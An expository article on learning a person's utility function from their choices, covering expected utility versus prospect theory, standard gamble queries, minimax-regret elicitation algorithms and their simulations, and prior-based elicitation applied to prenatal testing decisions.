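# Learning a person's utility function from their choices, under expected utility and under prospect theory

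## Utility functions, gambles and two models of risky choice

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking questions, usually so that a computer program can make or recommend decisions for them. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* (Hines, 2011) gives planning a trip when flights may be late, choosing a risky medical procedure, and running household appliances when electricity prices change as typical tasks. The program can do the arithmetic, but its only information about how much a missed connection or a side effect matters to the person is what they choose to reveal.

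In one of Hines's examples, a university bookstore offers a student $30 now for a used textbook. The student can instead leave the book on consignment and receive $80 if it sells and nothing if it does not. The student puts the chance of a sale at 70%. An *outcome* is a result the person may end up with, such as $30 here, or ten years of life in a medical decision. A *gamble* is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, so consignment is the gamble "$80 with probability 0.7, $0 with probability 0.3". Economists also call a gamble a "lottery" or "prospect". A *utility function*, u, assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better.

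Such numbers exist only if the person can compare any two outcomes and their preferences are not circular. The usual argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Someone who would pay $1 to swap A for B, $1 to swap B for C and $1 to swap C for A can end up with A again, $3 poorer.

### Expected utility

The older of the two models values a gamble by its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

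EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If u($0) = 0 and u($80) = 1, consignment has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A student who maximises expected utility therefore takes the $30 if u($30) is above 0.7 and consigns the book if it is below.

*Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) recounts that Daniel Bernoulli proposed the expected utility rule in 1738 to solve a puzzle about a coin game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet Bernoulli thought most people would pay only a small sum to play. His explanation was that people weigh the utility of money, which grows more slowly than the amount of money.

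Economists took up the idea in earnest only after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed, in the 1940s, that it follows from conditions on preferences alone. Starmer's version has three conditions. *Ordering* is the requirement just described, extended from outcomes to gambles. *Continuity* means that if a person likes q better than r and r better than s, then some mixture of q and s is exactly as good to them as r. The third condition is *independence*. If a person's preferences meet all three, there is a utility function such that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The person doesn't need to have these utilities in mind when choosing, as long as their preferences meet the conditions.

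The independence axiom concerns mixtures of gambles. Suppose a person likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B, and must pick one before a coin is tossed. On tails they get the gamble they picked, and on heads they get a third gamble, C, whichever they picked. Under independence, the person still likes the option with A in it at least as much as the one with B, whatever C is and however biased the coin. The reasoning is that the two options differ only on tails, where the choice is between A and B.

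Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence condition. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) report in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that several researchers recognised it in the late 1940s, and that Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published it in 1950. Its absence from the original axioms caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared the matter up in 1952. Starmer points out that the condition gives expected utility most of its empirical content, and most rival theories relax it.

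The theorem does not determine the utility function's zero point or unit. Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, changes the expected utility of every gamble from E to a·E + b, because the probabilities sum to 1. The ranking of gambles stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, and calling one outcome twice as good as another is as meaningless as calling 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C. Ratios of utility differences, however, stay the same when the scale changes.

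A nonlinear transformation of utility can change a person's choices between gambles even if it preserves the order of the outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1. The person prefers the middle outcome to an even chance of the other two, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.5. Squaring the utilities preserves their order but lowers the middle one to 0.36, so the person now prefers the gamble. Choices between gambles therefore determine the shape of the utility function, which choices between sure outcomes cannot do.

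A convenient utility scale gives the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1, since the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary. Someone who maximises expected utility is then indifferent between an outcome with a utility of 0.6 and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst.

This model represents every attitude to risk by the shape of u. A person who always prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff has a concave utility function, one that flattens as money increases. Starmer notes that the curve therefore combines two different things, how much the person values additional money and how they feel about taking chances.

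### Three thousand dollars for sure

Hines describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants two questions. The first was a choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, otherwise nothing. Eighty per cent of participants took the sure $3,000. The second was a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and 65% chose the 20% chance of $4,000. These majorities overlap, so at least 45% of participants must have made both choices.

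No utility function allows both. Set u($0) = 0, which the free zero point permits. Then:

- The first choice implies u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000).
- The second implies 0.2 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000), and multiplying by 4 gives 0.8 × u($4,000) > u($3,000).

The contradiction holds however much the person values the additional $1,000. The choices violate independence. The second question is equivalent to a draw in which three out of four tickets win nothing and the fourth wins either $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000, depending on which option the person chose. Overall, the options are a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The losing tickets are the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect the choice.

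Economists call this the common-ratio effect, because the two winning probabilities have the same ratio in both questions. The French economist Maurice Allais described it in 1953. As Starmer reads the experiments, people switch from the safer option to the riskier one in a predictable way as the probabilities shrink. A theory of choice is compatible with careless mistakes that fall equally often in both directions, but on this reading the switches do not follow that pattern.

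The switch is also easy to understand. In an example from Prelec (1998), *The Probability Weighting Function*, someone who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000 might still prefer one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000. Prelec writes that this "contradicts expected utility but not common sense". Certainty feels very different from a coin toss, while the difference between one and two chances in a million feels small.

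People other than students also violate independence. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 156 money managers to choose between a sure $25,000 and a bet on the next day's Dow Jones index that would pay $25,000, nothing or $75,000, and 68% took the sure sum. They then removed a $25,000 payment that both options gave in the same states of the market, and 77% chose the bet with the $75,000 prize. Independence rules out switching because of a payment common to both options, but 53% of the managers switched from the sure sum to the bet when that payment was removed.

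### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published a first version of their alternative in 1979. Their 1992 version, *cumulative prospect theory*, or prospect theory for short, has become the best-known rival to expected utility. In it, a gamble's value is still a weighted sum of utilities, but the weights are no longer the probabilities, and the utilities are assigned to gains and losses instead of final wealth.

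**The weighting function.** A function w(p) turns a stated probability into the weight it carries in a person's choice. It rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, and Tversky and Kahneman gave it this form:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1 the formula reduces to w(p) = p. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for the corresponding parameter for losses. For gains at p = 0.5, the numerator is 0.5^0.61 = 0.655. The two terms in the bracket sum to 1.310, and raising this to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.558, so w(0.5) = 0.655 / 1.558 = 0.42. The values for other probabilities are as follows.

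| Stated probability | Weight for gains | Weight for losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and for gains the switch comes at a probability of about one third. The weighting curve is steep at both ends and shallow in between. Raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.19 to its weight and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.29, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds only 0.05. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that people use impossibility and certainty as reference points, and a change in probability matters less the further it is from either.

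They recommend the formula for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Closer to 0 or 1, behaviour becomes erratic, and people may greatly overweight a tiny probability or ignore it altogether. Other formulas have much the same shape. Prelec derives one from axioms: w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1. Its curve always crosses the diagonal w(p) = p at 1/e, about 0.37.

Probability weighting resolves the $3,000 puzzle. With u($0) = 0 and u($4,000) = 1, a person takes the sure $3,000 in the first question if u($3,000) exceeds w(0.8), which is 0.61. The same person takes the $4,000 gamble in the second question if w(0.2) exceeds w(0.25) × u($3,000), which is true when u($3,000) is below 0.90. So anyone whose u($3,000) is between 0.61 and 0.90 gives both answers.

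**Weights that depend on rank.** Applying w to each outcome's probability separately can misvalue a gamble, because the weights need not add up to 1. In an even chance of $100 or $101, each outcome gets a weight of 0.42. The weights total only 0.84, so the gamble is valued below a sure $100, although it can never pay less than that. With ten outcomes at 10% each, the weights total almost 1.9 and the gamble is valued too highly. Starmer reports that most theorists came to see such results as fatal to any model that weights outcomes one by one.

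John Quiggin's remedy, published in 1982, was to transform cumulative probabilities. The outcomes are ranked from best to worst. For gains, the best outcome, with probability p₁, gets the weight w(p₁). The second best gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), the third w(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − w(p₁ + p₂), and so on down to the worst. The weights now total 1, and improving an outcome can never make the gamble less attractive. For two prizes, Prelec reads the rule as applying w to the chance of gaining *at least* the smaller prize and to the lesser chance of also gaining the difference between the two.

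**The reference point and loss aversion.** A person counts outcomes as gains or losses against a *reference point*, often what they have at present. For losses the ranking starts from the other end, so the worst loss gets the weight w(p) of its own probability and milder losses get the increments. The gamble's total value is the sum of its gain part and its loss part. Tversky and Kahneman's utility function (they call it a value function) has its zero at the reference point and bends there:

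u(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and u(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent makes the curve flatten slightly as gains or losses grow. The factor 2.25 makes a loss count for more than a gain of equal size, which is called *loss aversion*.

One set of questions in the 1992 experiment shows the effect of the reference point. Participants compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount, and named the amount that would make the two equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so it took a best outcome $62 higher to make up for a worst outcome $30 lower. In another version, every fixed amount was $70 higher, so no losses were possible, and a best outcome $29 higher was enough to make up for the same $30 difference. Seventy dollars barely changes a person's total wealth, so a utility function defined on wealth can't easily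 explain why the answers differed, but the difference would make sense if people dislike crossing from gain into loss.

The reference point is also the least settled part of the theory. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory predicts how a person will frame a problem, and a program that assumes the wrong reference point will mistake gains for losses. *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects* (Hines and Larson, 2010) avoids this difficulty by treating every outcome as a gain, so utilities can still be scaled from 0 to 1. When some outcomes are losses, the zero of the utility function has to stay at the reference point, and the weights of a mixed gamble need not total 1.

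The standard parameters come from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat $25. A computer showed a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then chose again with seven amounts spaced more closely, which narrowed the range. The midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest refused was taken as the student's *certainty equivalent*, the sure outcome a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. The median certainty equivalent was $14 for a 5% chance of $100 and $78 for a 95% chance, which shows risk seeking at the low probability and marked risk aversion at the high one. The pattern reversed for losses, and 22 of the 25 students showed the full fourfold pattern.

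The individual answers were noisy. When students faced the same gamble again in a later session, the two sets of certainty equivalents correlated at only 0.55 on average. The published parameters are medians of separate fits, and together they do not describe a typical student. They imply that a 50-50 gamble that risks losing $100 becomes acceptable when the possible gain reaches about $274, but the students' median answer was $202. Later work has still relied heavily on these figures, and has also found choices that prospect theory does not fit.

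### One gamble under both models

Two people face a gamble with equal chances of $100, $50 and nothing. They have the same utility function, Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, rescaled so that $0 has utility 0, $50 has utility 0.543 and $100 has utility 1. The first person maximises expected utility. The second follows prospect theory with γ = 0.61, for which w(1/3) = 0.336 and w(2/3) = 0.513.

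| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Weight under prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 0.333 | w(1/3) = 0.336 |
| $50 | 0.543 | 0.333 | w(2/3) − w(1/3) = 0.177 |
| $0 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 − w(2/3) = 0.487 |

The gamble is worth 0.333 × 1 + 0.333 × 0.543 = 0.514 to the first person and 0.336 × 1 + 0.177 × 0.543 = 0.432 to the second. Their certainty equivalents are about $47 and $39. Since the average payoff is $50, the first person would give up about $3 to avoid the risk and the second about $11, and the difference between them comes entirely from the weights.

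Most of the weight that the middle outcome lost has gone to the worst one. (Hines gives weights of 0.367, 0.193 and 0.44 for the same kind of gamble, which show the same pattern but do not follow from a parameter of 0.61.) The weight on the $50 also depends on its rank among the outcomes. In a gamble with equal chances of $50, $20 and nothing, it would be the best outcome, and its weight would rise from 0.177 to 0.336 with no change in its probability.

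### Describing choices and guiding them

A *descriptive* model describes how people choose, and a *normative* model sets out how they ought to choose. Experiments can refute a descriptive model. The $3,000 experiment counts against expected utility as a description, but it does not settle whether the people who made both choices made a mistake. Nor is the appeal of the independence axiom evidence that anybody obeys it. Hines calls expected utility the standard "prescriptive" model of how people should reason about risk, and prospect theory the standard model of how they actually do. Starmer notes that economists widely accept the first judgement, though some contest it.

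A program that decides for someone needs a model to interpret the person's answers and a model to pick a decision once it has a utility function. Expected utility commonly serves as both, but the two models can differ, and the choice of the second can change the decision. For example, if someone answers the $3,000 questions in line with the 1992 medians, and the program interprets those answers with prospect theory, the person's utility for $3,000 is 0.776 on a scale where $4,000 has utility 1. If the program also uses prospect theory to pick, it reproduces both of the person's choices. If it uses expected utility to pick, it compares 0.776 with 0.8 in the first question and 0.194 with 0.2 in the second. It then chooses the $4,000 gamble both times, overriding the person's choice of a sure $3,000.

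## Asking questions until the worst possible regret is small

Suppose the student with the textbook maximises expected utility and answers every question without error. A program can then use expected utility both to interpret the answers and to pick the decision, and the only unknowns are the student's utilities. Few people can directly state their utility for $30 as a number from 0 to 1, but to advise the student, the program only has to find out whether u($30) is above or below 0.7.

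### The standard gamble query

In a *standard gamble query*, the person makes a choice instead of giving a number. The program names an outcome x and a probability p, and the person chooses between x for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the gamble's expected utility is p, just as consignment's was 0.7.

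Taking the sure outcome therefore implies u(x) ≥ p, and taking the gamble implies u(x) ≤ p. Hines points out that the bookstore's offer is a standard gamble query with x = $30 and p = 0.7.

Each answer moves one bound on one utility. At the start, u(x) could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A query at 0.5 halves that range, and each later query at the midpoint of the remaining range halves it again, so after seven answers the range is narrower than 0.01. Doing this for every outcome soon becomes tedious, though, since a flight-booking problem with 64 outcomes would take more than 400 questions.

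The utility functions that agree with all the answers so far make up the *feasible set*, C. If the program has asked only standard gamble queries, C is defined by a lower and an upper bound on each outcome's utility, and the bounds for one outcome do not depend on those for another. The program has to pick a decision or another question knowing only that the person's utilities lie within these bounds.

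### Regret and minimax regret

The *regret* of a decision d is the utility a person loses by taking d when a better decision was available:

R(d, u) = max over d′ of [EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u)]

The program cannot compute this, because it does not know u. It can, however, compute the most by which d could fall short of one particular rival, d′, under any utility function in the feasible set. This is the *pairwise maximum regret*:

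PMR(d, d′, C) = max over u in C of [EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u)]

The *maximum regret* of d is its pairwise maximum regret against the worst rival:

MR(d, C) = max over d′ of PMR(d, d′, C)

*Minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret that any available decision can guarantee:

MMR(C) = min over d of MR(d, C)

The definition works as if the program commits to a decision and an adversary then picks whichever feasible utility function makes that decision look worst. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the criterion for people who do not know the state of the world. Here the probabilities of all the outcomes are known, but the person's utilities are not.

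In the bookstore example, selling is worth u($30) to the student and consigning is worth 0.7. Consigning can be worse than selling by at most 0.3, if u($30) = 1, while selling can be worse than consigning by as much as 0.7, if u($30) = 0. Before asking any questions, the program therefore recommends consigning, and minimax regret is 0.3.

In the next query, the student chooses between $30 for sure and a 50% chance of $80. If the student takes the gamble, u($30) is at most 0.5. Consigning is then better at every remaining value, so no more questions are needed. If the student takes the sure $30, u($30) is at least 0.5. Selling can then lose at most 0.2, while consigning can still lose 0.3, so the program changes its recommendation to selling.

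| Answer at 0.5 | Range of u($30) | Worst regret, consigning | Worst regret, selling | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Takes the gamble | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Takes the sure $30 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A query can lower the bound on regret and still lead to a worse decision. When a student with u($30) = 0.6 takes the sure $30, the program switches from consigning, which was right for this student, to selling. The bound falls from 0.3 to 0.2, but the actual regret rises from 0 to 0.1. Another query at 0.7 would correct the mistake. In simulations, Hines found many cases where the bound fell and the regret rose.

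Linear programs can compute minimax regret because expected utility is linear in the unknown utilities. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to inequalities between such sums, and standard software solves even large ones quickly. For a given d and d′, the quantity to maximise is the sum over all outcomes of

[Pr(x under d′) − Pr(x under d)] × u(x)

Because the probabilities are known, each answer adds a linear inequality on the utilities. The algorithm solves one linear program for every ordered pair of different decisions (6,480 for 81 decisions) to find each decision's maximum regret and the smallest of these maximums.

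The worst case is even easier to find when each outcome's utility has its own separate bounds. The worst case for d puts u(x) at its upper bound if the rival makes x more likely than d does, and at its lower bound if the rival makes x less likely. Selling makes the $30 more likely than consigning does, so the worst case for consigning puts u($30) at its upper bound of 1. Linear programming becomes necessary when an answer relates two unknown utilities, as when a person prefers one intermediate outcome to another.

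### Choosing the next question

The program could have asked the student about 0.7 straight away, because that query is the student's actual choice. But most decisions spread their probability over several outcomes, so no single query is sure to settle them. The program therefore computes minimax regret, asks a question, uses the answer to tighten a bound, and repeats. It stops when minimax regret falls below a threshold, or when the burden on the person of another question would outweigh its likely benefit.

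The hard part is choosing a question, because the program can ask about any outcome at any of the infinitely many probabilities between that outcome's two bounds. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) showed that the program needs to examine only a few of these questions.

The minimax regret that remains after a query about outcome x at probability p depends on the answer. If the person takes the gamble, p becomes the upper bound on u(x). A higher p leaves more values of u(x) possible, so the remaining regret stays level or rises as p increases. If the person takes the sure outcome, p becomes the lower bound, and the remaining regret stays level or falls as p increases. Wang and Boutilier proved that both curves of regret against p consist of straight segments.

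Suppose first that the program learned that u(x) was exactly p. The pairwise maximum regret of d against d′ would then be a straight line in p, with slope Pr(x under d′) − Pr(x under d), since the other outcomes contribute a fixed amount. But someone who takes the gamble reveals only that u(x) is *at most* p, so the worst case may be at a lower value. If the line slopes down, the worst case is always at the lower bound of u(x), so the line is replaced by a flat one at its height there. If the line slopes up, it stays the same. The program then takes the highest line for each decision and the lowest of the resulting curves, which is still made up of straight pieces.

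In the bookstore example, if the student takes the gamble, the remaining regret is 0 for any p up to 0.7 and p − 0.7 above that. If the student takes the sure $30, the remaining regret is 0.3 for any p up to 0.4, then falls linearly to 0 at p = 0.7 and stays there. The query at p = 0.7 is the only one certain to leave no regret, because only there is the remaining regret 0 after either choice.

The program still needs a way to compare queries, because it does not know which answer it will get. Wang and Boutilier tried three measures of how much a query lowers minimax regret:

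- *Maximin improvement* is the reduction after the less helpful of the two answers. It is greatest where the two curves meet.
- *Average improvement* is the mean of the reductions after the two answers. It is greatest at a corner of one of the curves.
- *Expected improvement* weights each reduction by the probability of the answer. If u(x) is equally likely to be anywhere between its bounds a and b, the person takes the sure outcome with probability (b − p)/(b − a). Between corners, this gives a quadratic function of p, which the program can maximise with a formula.

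For each of them, the computing time grows in proportion to the number of outcomes and to the square of the number of decisions.

Maximin and average improvement can both stall, as in this example. A program has to pick one of three holidays, A, B and C. Each leads with certainty to its own outcome, whose utility could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best and worst outcomes appear only in the queries, for comparison. Minimax regret starts at 1, because whichever holiday the program picks could have utility 0 while another has utility 1.

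Suppose the person must choose between A for sure and a gamble at probability p. If they choose A, it is worth at least p, and picking it risks a regret of at most 1 − p. If they choose the gamble, minimax regret stays at 1, since B could still be worthless and C perfect, or the reverse. Queries about B and C work the same way.

- The maximin improvement of every query is zero, so the program gives up with minimax regret still at 1.
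- The average improvement is p/2, which is greatest at p = 1. The program therefore asks whether the person prefers A to the best outcome for certain. The answer is a foregone conclusion, the program learns nothing, and the same query comes out on top again.
- The expected improvement is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. The program asks a useful question.

Wang and Boutilier proved that expected improvement never stalls. As long as minimax regret is above zero, some query has a positive expected improvement, and at least one answer to the query with the highest expected improvement lowers minimax regret. The assumption that all utilities between the bounds are equally likely may be wrong, but an error there costs only additional questions. The program uses the probabilities to choose queries and leaves them out when it evaluates decisions, so the guarantee is unaffected. (Other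 methods use a probability distribution over utility functions to pick the decision too.)

All three measures look only one question ahead, so they can undervalue a question that guarantees an improvement only in combination with another. Suppose the person choosing a holiday takes the gamble when the program asks about A at 0.5. This leaves minimax regret unchanged, but asking about B at 0.5 will now reduce it to 0.5 whatever the answer. Either B is worth at least 0.5, so choosing B limits regret to 0.5, or A and B are both worth at most 0.5, so choosing C does.

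To find such sequences, a program would have to consider every question, both answers to it, every follow-up question, and so on. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, judged this infeasible for all but the smallest problems. On their large problems, recomputing minimax regret for both answers to every candidate question took too much computation even for a single step, so they also tested rules that needed less.

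The simplest rule, *halve-largest-gap*, is to find the outcome with the widest gap between its utility bounds and ask at the midpoint. The number of questions it needs has a known limit, because minimax regret can never exceed the widest gap. To see why, take the decision with the highest possible expected utility. Its expected utility can fall below that value by at most the widest gap, and no other decision can exceed that value, so its regret is at most the widest gap. With n unknown utilities, the rule brings minimax regret down to ε or less after at most n × log₂(1/ε) questions, with the logarithm rounded up. For eight utilities and a target of 0.1, that is 32 questions. Boutilier and colleagues proved the bound for decisions without risk, and Hines extended it to gambles.

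Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, apply the same idea to amounts of money, which form a continuum. They assume that the person is risk-averse, so the utility function is concave and an answer about one amount can tighten the bounds on the others. They also limit how steeply utility can rise, in their example to ten times the slope of a straight line from the worst outcome to the best. The bounds are then furthest apart at a tenth of the largest amount, where utility could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, so the first query is a choice between that amount for certain and a 55% chance of the largest. They prove that repeating this procedure converges on the true utility function. In their simulations, it converged much faster than asking about randomly chosen amounts.

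Unlike halving the widest gap, the *current-solution* rule takes account of which decisions are available. It compares the decision the program would recommend now with the alternative that could beat it by the most. In the version Hines gives for gambles, the program takes the difference between an outcome's probabilities under these two decisions, multiplies it by the outcome's gap, and asks about the outcome with the largest product. An outcome that is equally likely under both decisions cannot affect the comparison, however uncertain its utility is.

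Boutilier and colleagues tested their version on a simulated car-rental problem with 150 unknown quantities. In 80 questions, it reduced average minimax regret from 18% to under 2% of the best achievable utility. Halving the widest gap did much worse because it asked about combinations of features that no available car had.

### Simulated bidders, simulated travellers and real people

Wang and Boutilier first tested their three measures on an auction problem. A bidder can make a low, medium or high bid for each of three goods and knows the chance of winning at each level. This gives 27 decisions and eight outcomes, one for each combination of goods the bidder might win. Each combination needs its own utility because two goods may be worth a lot together but little apart. The researchers drew 40 utility functions at random, and a computer used each one to answer up to 40 queries.

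With expected improvement, average minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 queries and to about 0.04 after 40. The actual regret was much smaller, below 0.1 after five queries and close to zero within 20. Average improvement left a minimax regret of 0.18 after 40 queries, which was worse than asking random questions. Maximin improvement did worst. It stalled in every run after at most five queries, with an average minimax regret of 0.8 and an actual regret of 0.3.

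A version with four goods had 81 decisions and 16 outcomes. Expected improvement again did best, and average improvement now beat random questions. The third problem was choosing a flight from Toronto to San Francisco, where the outcomes combined delays, missed connections, the journey to the hotel and the risk of losing the room. Expected improvement easily beat random questions there too.

In one variant of the flight problem, the researchers drew the utilities from a sharply peaked distribution, and the program used a rough approximation of it to choose questions. Actual regret reached zero within four queries in every run. When the program instead assumed that all utilities were equally likely, regret still fell very quickly.

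These simulated users maximised expected utility and never made a mistake. The experiments therefore show how well the program chooses questions when its model of the person is right, but not whether that model fits real people. The number of questions, at least, is realistic for an important decision. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, needed roughly 40 comparisons per participant to learn people's priorities for a transplant system.

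An experiment with real people provides some evidence that carefully chosen questions lead to better recommendations. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked 193 online workers to compare policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each worker answered ten questions chosen by a program and ten random ones. The program then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the worker picked between the two. Of the 155 workers with a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the program's questions and 61 chose the other.

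This supports Wang and Boutilier's method only indirectly, because the workers compared policies instead of answering standard gamble queries, and the program maximised worst-case utility rather than minimising worst-case regret. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) reports simulations of a minimax-regret version of such a procedure. The average guaranteed regret was 0.31, against 0.41 to 0.62 for the other methods tested.

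### What minimax regret guarantees

If the person's true utility function u is in the feasible set, the recommended decision d* satisfies

EU(d*, u) ≥ EU(best decision, u) − MMR(C)

The regret of d* under the true utility function is at most its regret under the worst feasible one, which is MMR(C). So when minimax regret is zero, d* is optimal, even if most of the utilities are still known only roughly.

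A regret of 0.1 is as bad as moving ten percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the worst. For the student, that means lowering the chance of $80 by ten percentage points. When the worst outcome is death, even a regret of 0.01 is large, so a sensible threshold depends on what the best and worst outcomes are.

The guarantee holds for each person, whereas a method that minimises average regret can serve most people well and a few badly. Boutilier and colleagues mention that this has caused disputes with clients of automated procurement systems, who want a firm limit on how much money they might be missing out on.

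The guarantee depends on the true utility function being in the feasible set. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single mistaken answer can exclude it, and so can an honest answer from a person who weights probabilities. The guarantee also covers only the decisions the program has compared. A new flight on the timetable could beat the recommended one by more than the old bound, so the program may need to ask more questions.

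Critics of minimax regret object that an option nobody chooses can change the recommendation. Suppose two utility functions are still feasible. Option A is worth 0.6 under the first and 0.3 under the second, and option B is worth 0.3 and 0.5. The worst regret is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so the program recommends A. Now add option C, worth 0 and 0.9. The worst regrets become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, so the recommendation moves from A to B, although the values of A and B have not changed. This would be odd in someone who knew their own preferences, but it does limited damage when the preferences are still uncertain, because the recommended option can never fall short of the best one by more than the minimax regret, and that shortfall disappears when minimax regret reaches zero.

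The more common complaint is that the criterion is too cautious, since it assumes an adversary who does not exist. Boutilier and colleagues reply that a few well-chosen questions usually reduce minimax regret to a very low level, so the criterion's pessimism does little harm. Hines measured how pessimistic the criterion is before any questions are asked. He simulated 500 users with utility functions u(x) = x^β, drawing β at random between 0.5 and 1, and gave each user 20 outcomes and ten random decisions.

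| What the program assumes | Average minimax regret | Average actual regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the order of the outcomes | 0.451 | 0.052 |
| Higher outcomes are never worse | 0.123 | 0.008 |

Minimax regret overstated the actual regret by roughly a factor of ten in both cases. The complaint therefore applies much more to the number than to the decision, which was usually good. The caution does lead to extra questions, because the program keeps asking after it has found a good enough decision. In the second row, the modest assumption that higher outcomes are never worse led to both better decisions and stronger guarantees.

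However, a program cannot reliably estimate the actual regret by dividing its bound by ten. Hines proved that the actual regret can always equal minimax regret, because some feasible utility function produces that much regret, and it may be the person's. Even when the bound is too high, the size of the gap is unknown. Suppose minimax regret is 0.1 and an actual regret of 0.01 is acceptable. At the ratio in the first row of the table, the actual regret would be about 0.0115, so the program should ask another question. At the ratio in the second row, it would be about 0.0065, so the program could stop.

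## Prior beliefs, inconsistent answers and outcomes with many attributes

A feasible set does not indicate which of its utility functions are more likely. A clinic that has interviewed fifty patients about an operation knows which preferences are common, and can use this to better estimate the next patient's utility function. It can express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the utility functions the patient might have, and revise it after each answer.

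### A prior over utility functions

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program based on this idea. The program picks the decision with the highest *expected expected utility*, which is the decision's expected utility averaged over all the utility functions the person might have. Because expected utility is linear in the utilities, the program can replace each outcome's uncertain utility with its mean and calculate expected utility only once.

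In the textbook example, suppose the program considers every value of u($30) from 0 to 1 equally likely. The mean is 0.5, so selling has an expected utility of 0.5. Consigning has an expected utility of 0.7, so the program would consign. It then offers the student a choice between $30 for sure and a gamble on $80 at probability p. If the student takes the gamble, the program discards the values above p, the mean falls to p/2, and consigning is still better. If the student takes the sure $30, the program discards the values below p and the mean rises to (1 + p)/2. At p = 0.5 the new mean is 0.75, which is above 0.7, so the program switches to selling.

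The *value of information* of a question is the average amount by which its answer will raise expected expected utility. At p = 0.5, the student is equally likely to give either answer. The best decision is still worth 0.7 after one answer and is worth 0.75 after the other, so the question is worth 0.025. For any p above 0.4 the value is (1 − p)(p − 0.4)/2, which peaks at 0.045 when p = 0.7. No question about the $30 could be worth more, because the decision depends only on whether u($30) is above or below 0.7. Chajewska and colleagues proved more generally that the most valuable probability to ask about is always one at which two decisions tie, so the program has only a finite list to check.

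The researchers applied their model to prenatal testing. A pregnant woman has to decide whether to test for a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome, which test to have, and whether to end the pregnancy after seeing the result. Both available tests raised the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raised it more than amniocentesis, but it was more accurate and could be done earlier. Doctors often used a single utility function for all patients, which led to the advice that every woman over 35 should have a test. In the researchers' model, the best choice depended heavily on how the woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

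The model had 108 outcomes. The researchers based the prior on 51 utility functions from an earlier study of pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. They estimated the prior from four fifths of the women at a time and tested the program on the rest, answering its questions from each woman's recorded utilities. The program stopped when its estimate of the average loss from stopping fell below a threshold. The ranges in the table cover mothers of different ages.

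| Threshold | Average number of questions | Average utility lost | Largest utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Tighter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

These are very few questions for 108 outcomes, and they were also fairly easy. The probability in the first question was on average 0.41 away from the one at which the woman would have been indifferent, and people answer most reliably when the two are far apart.

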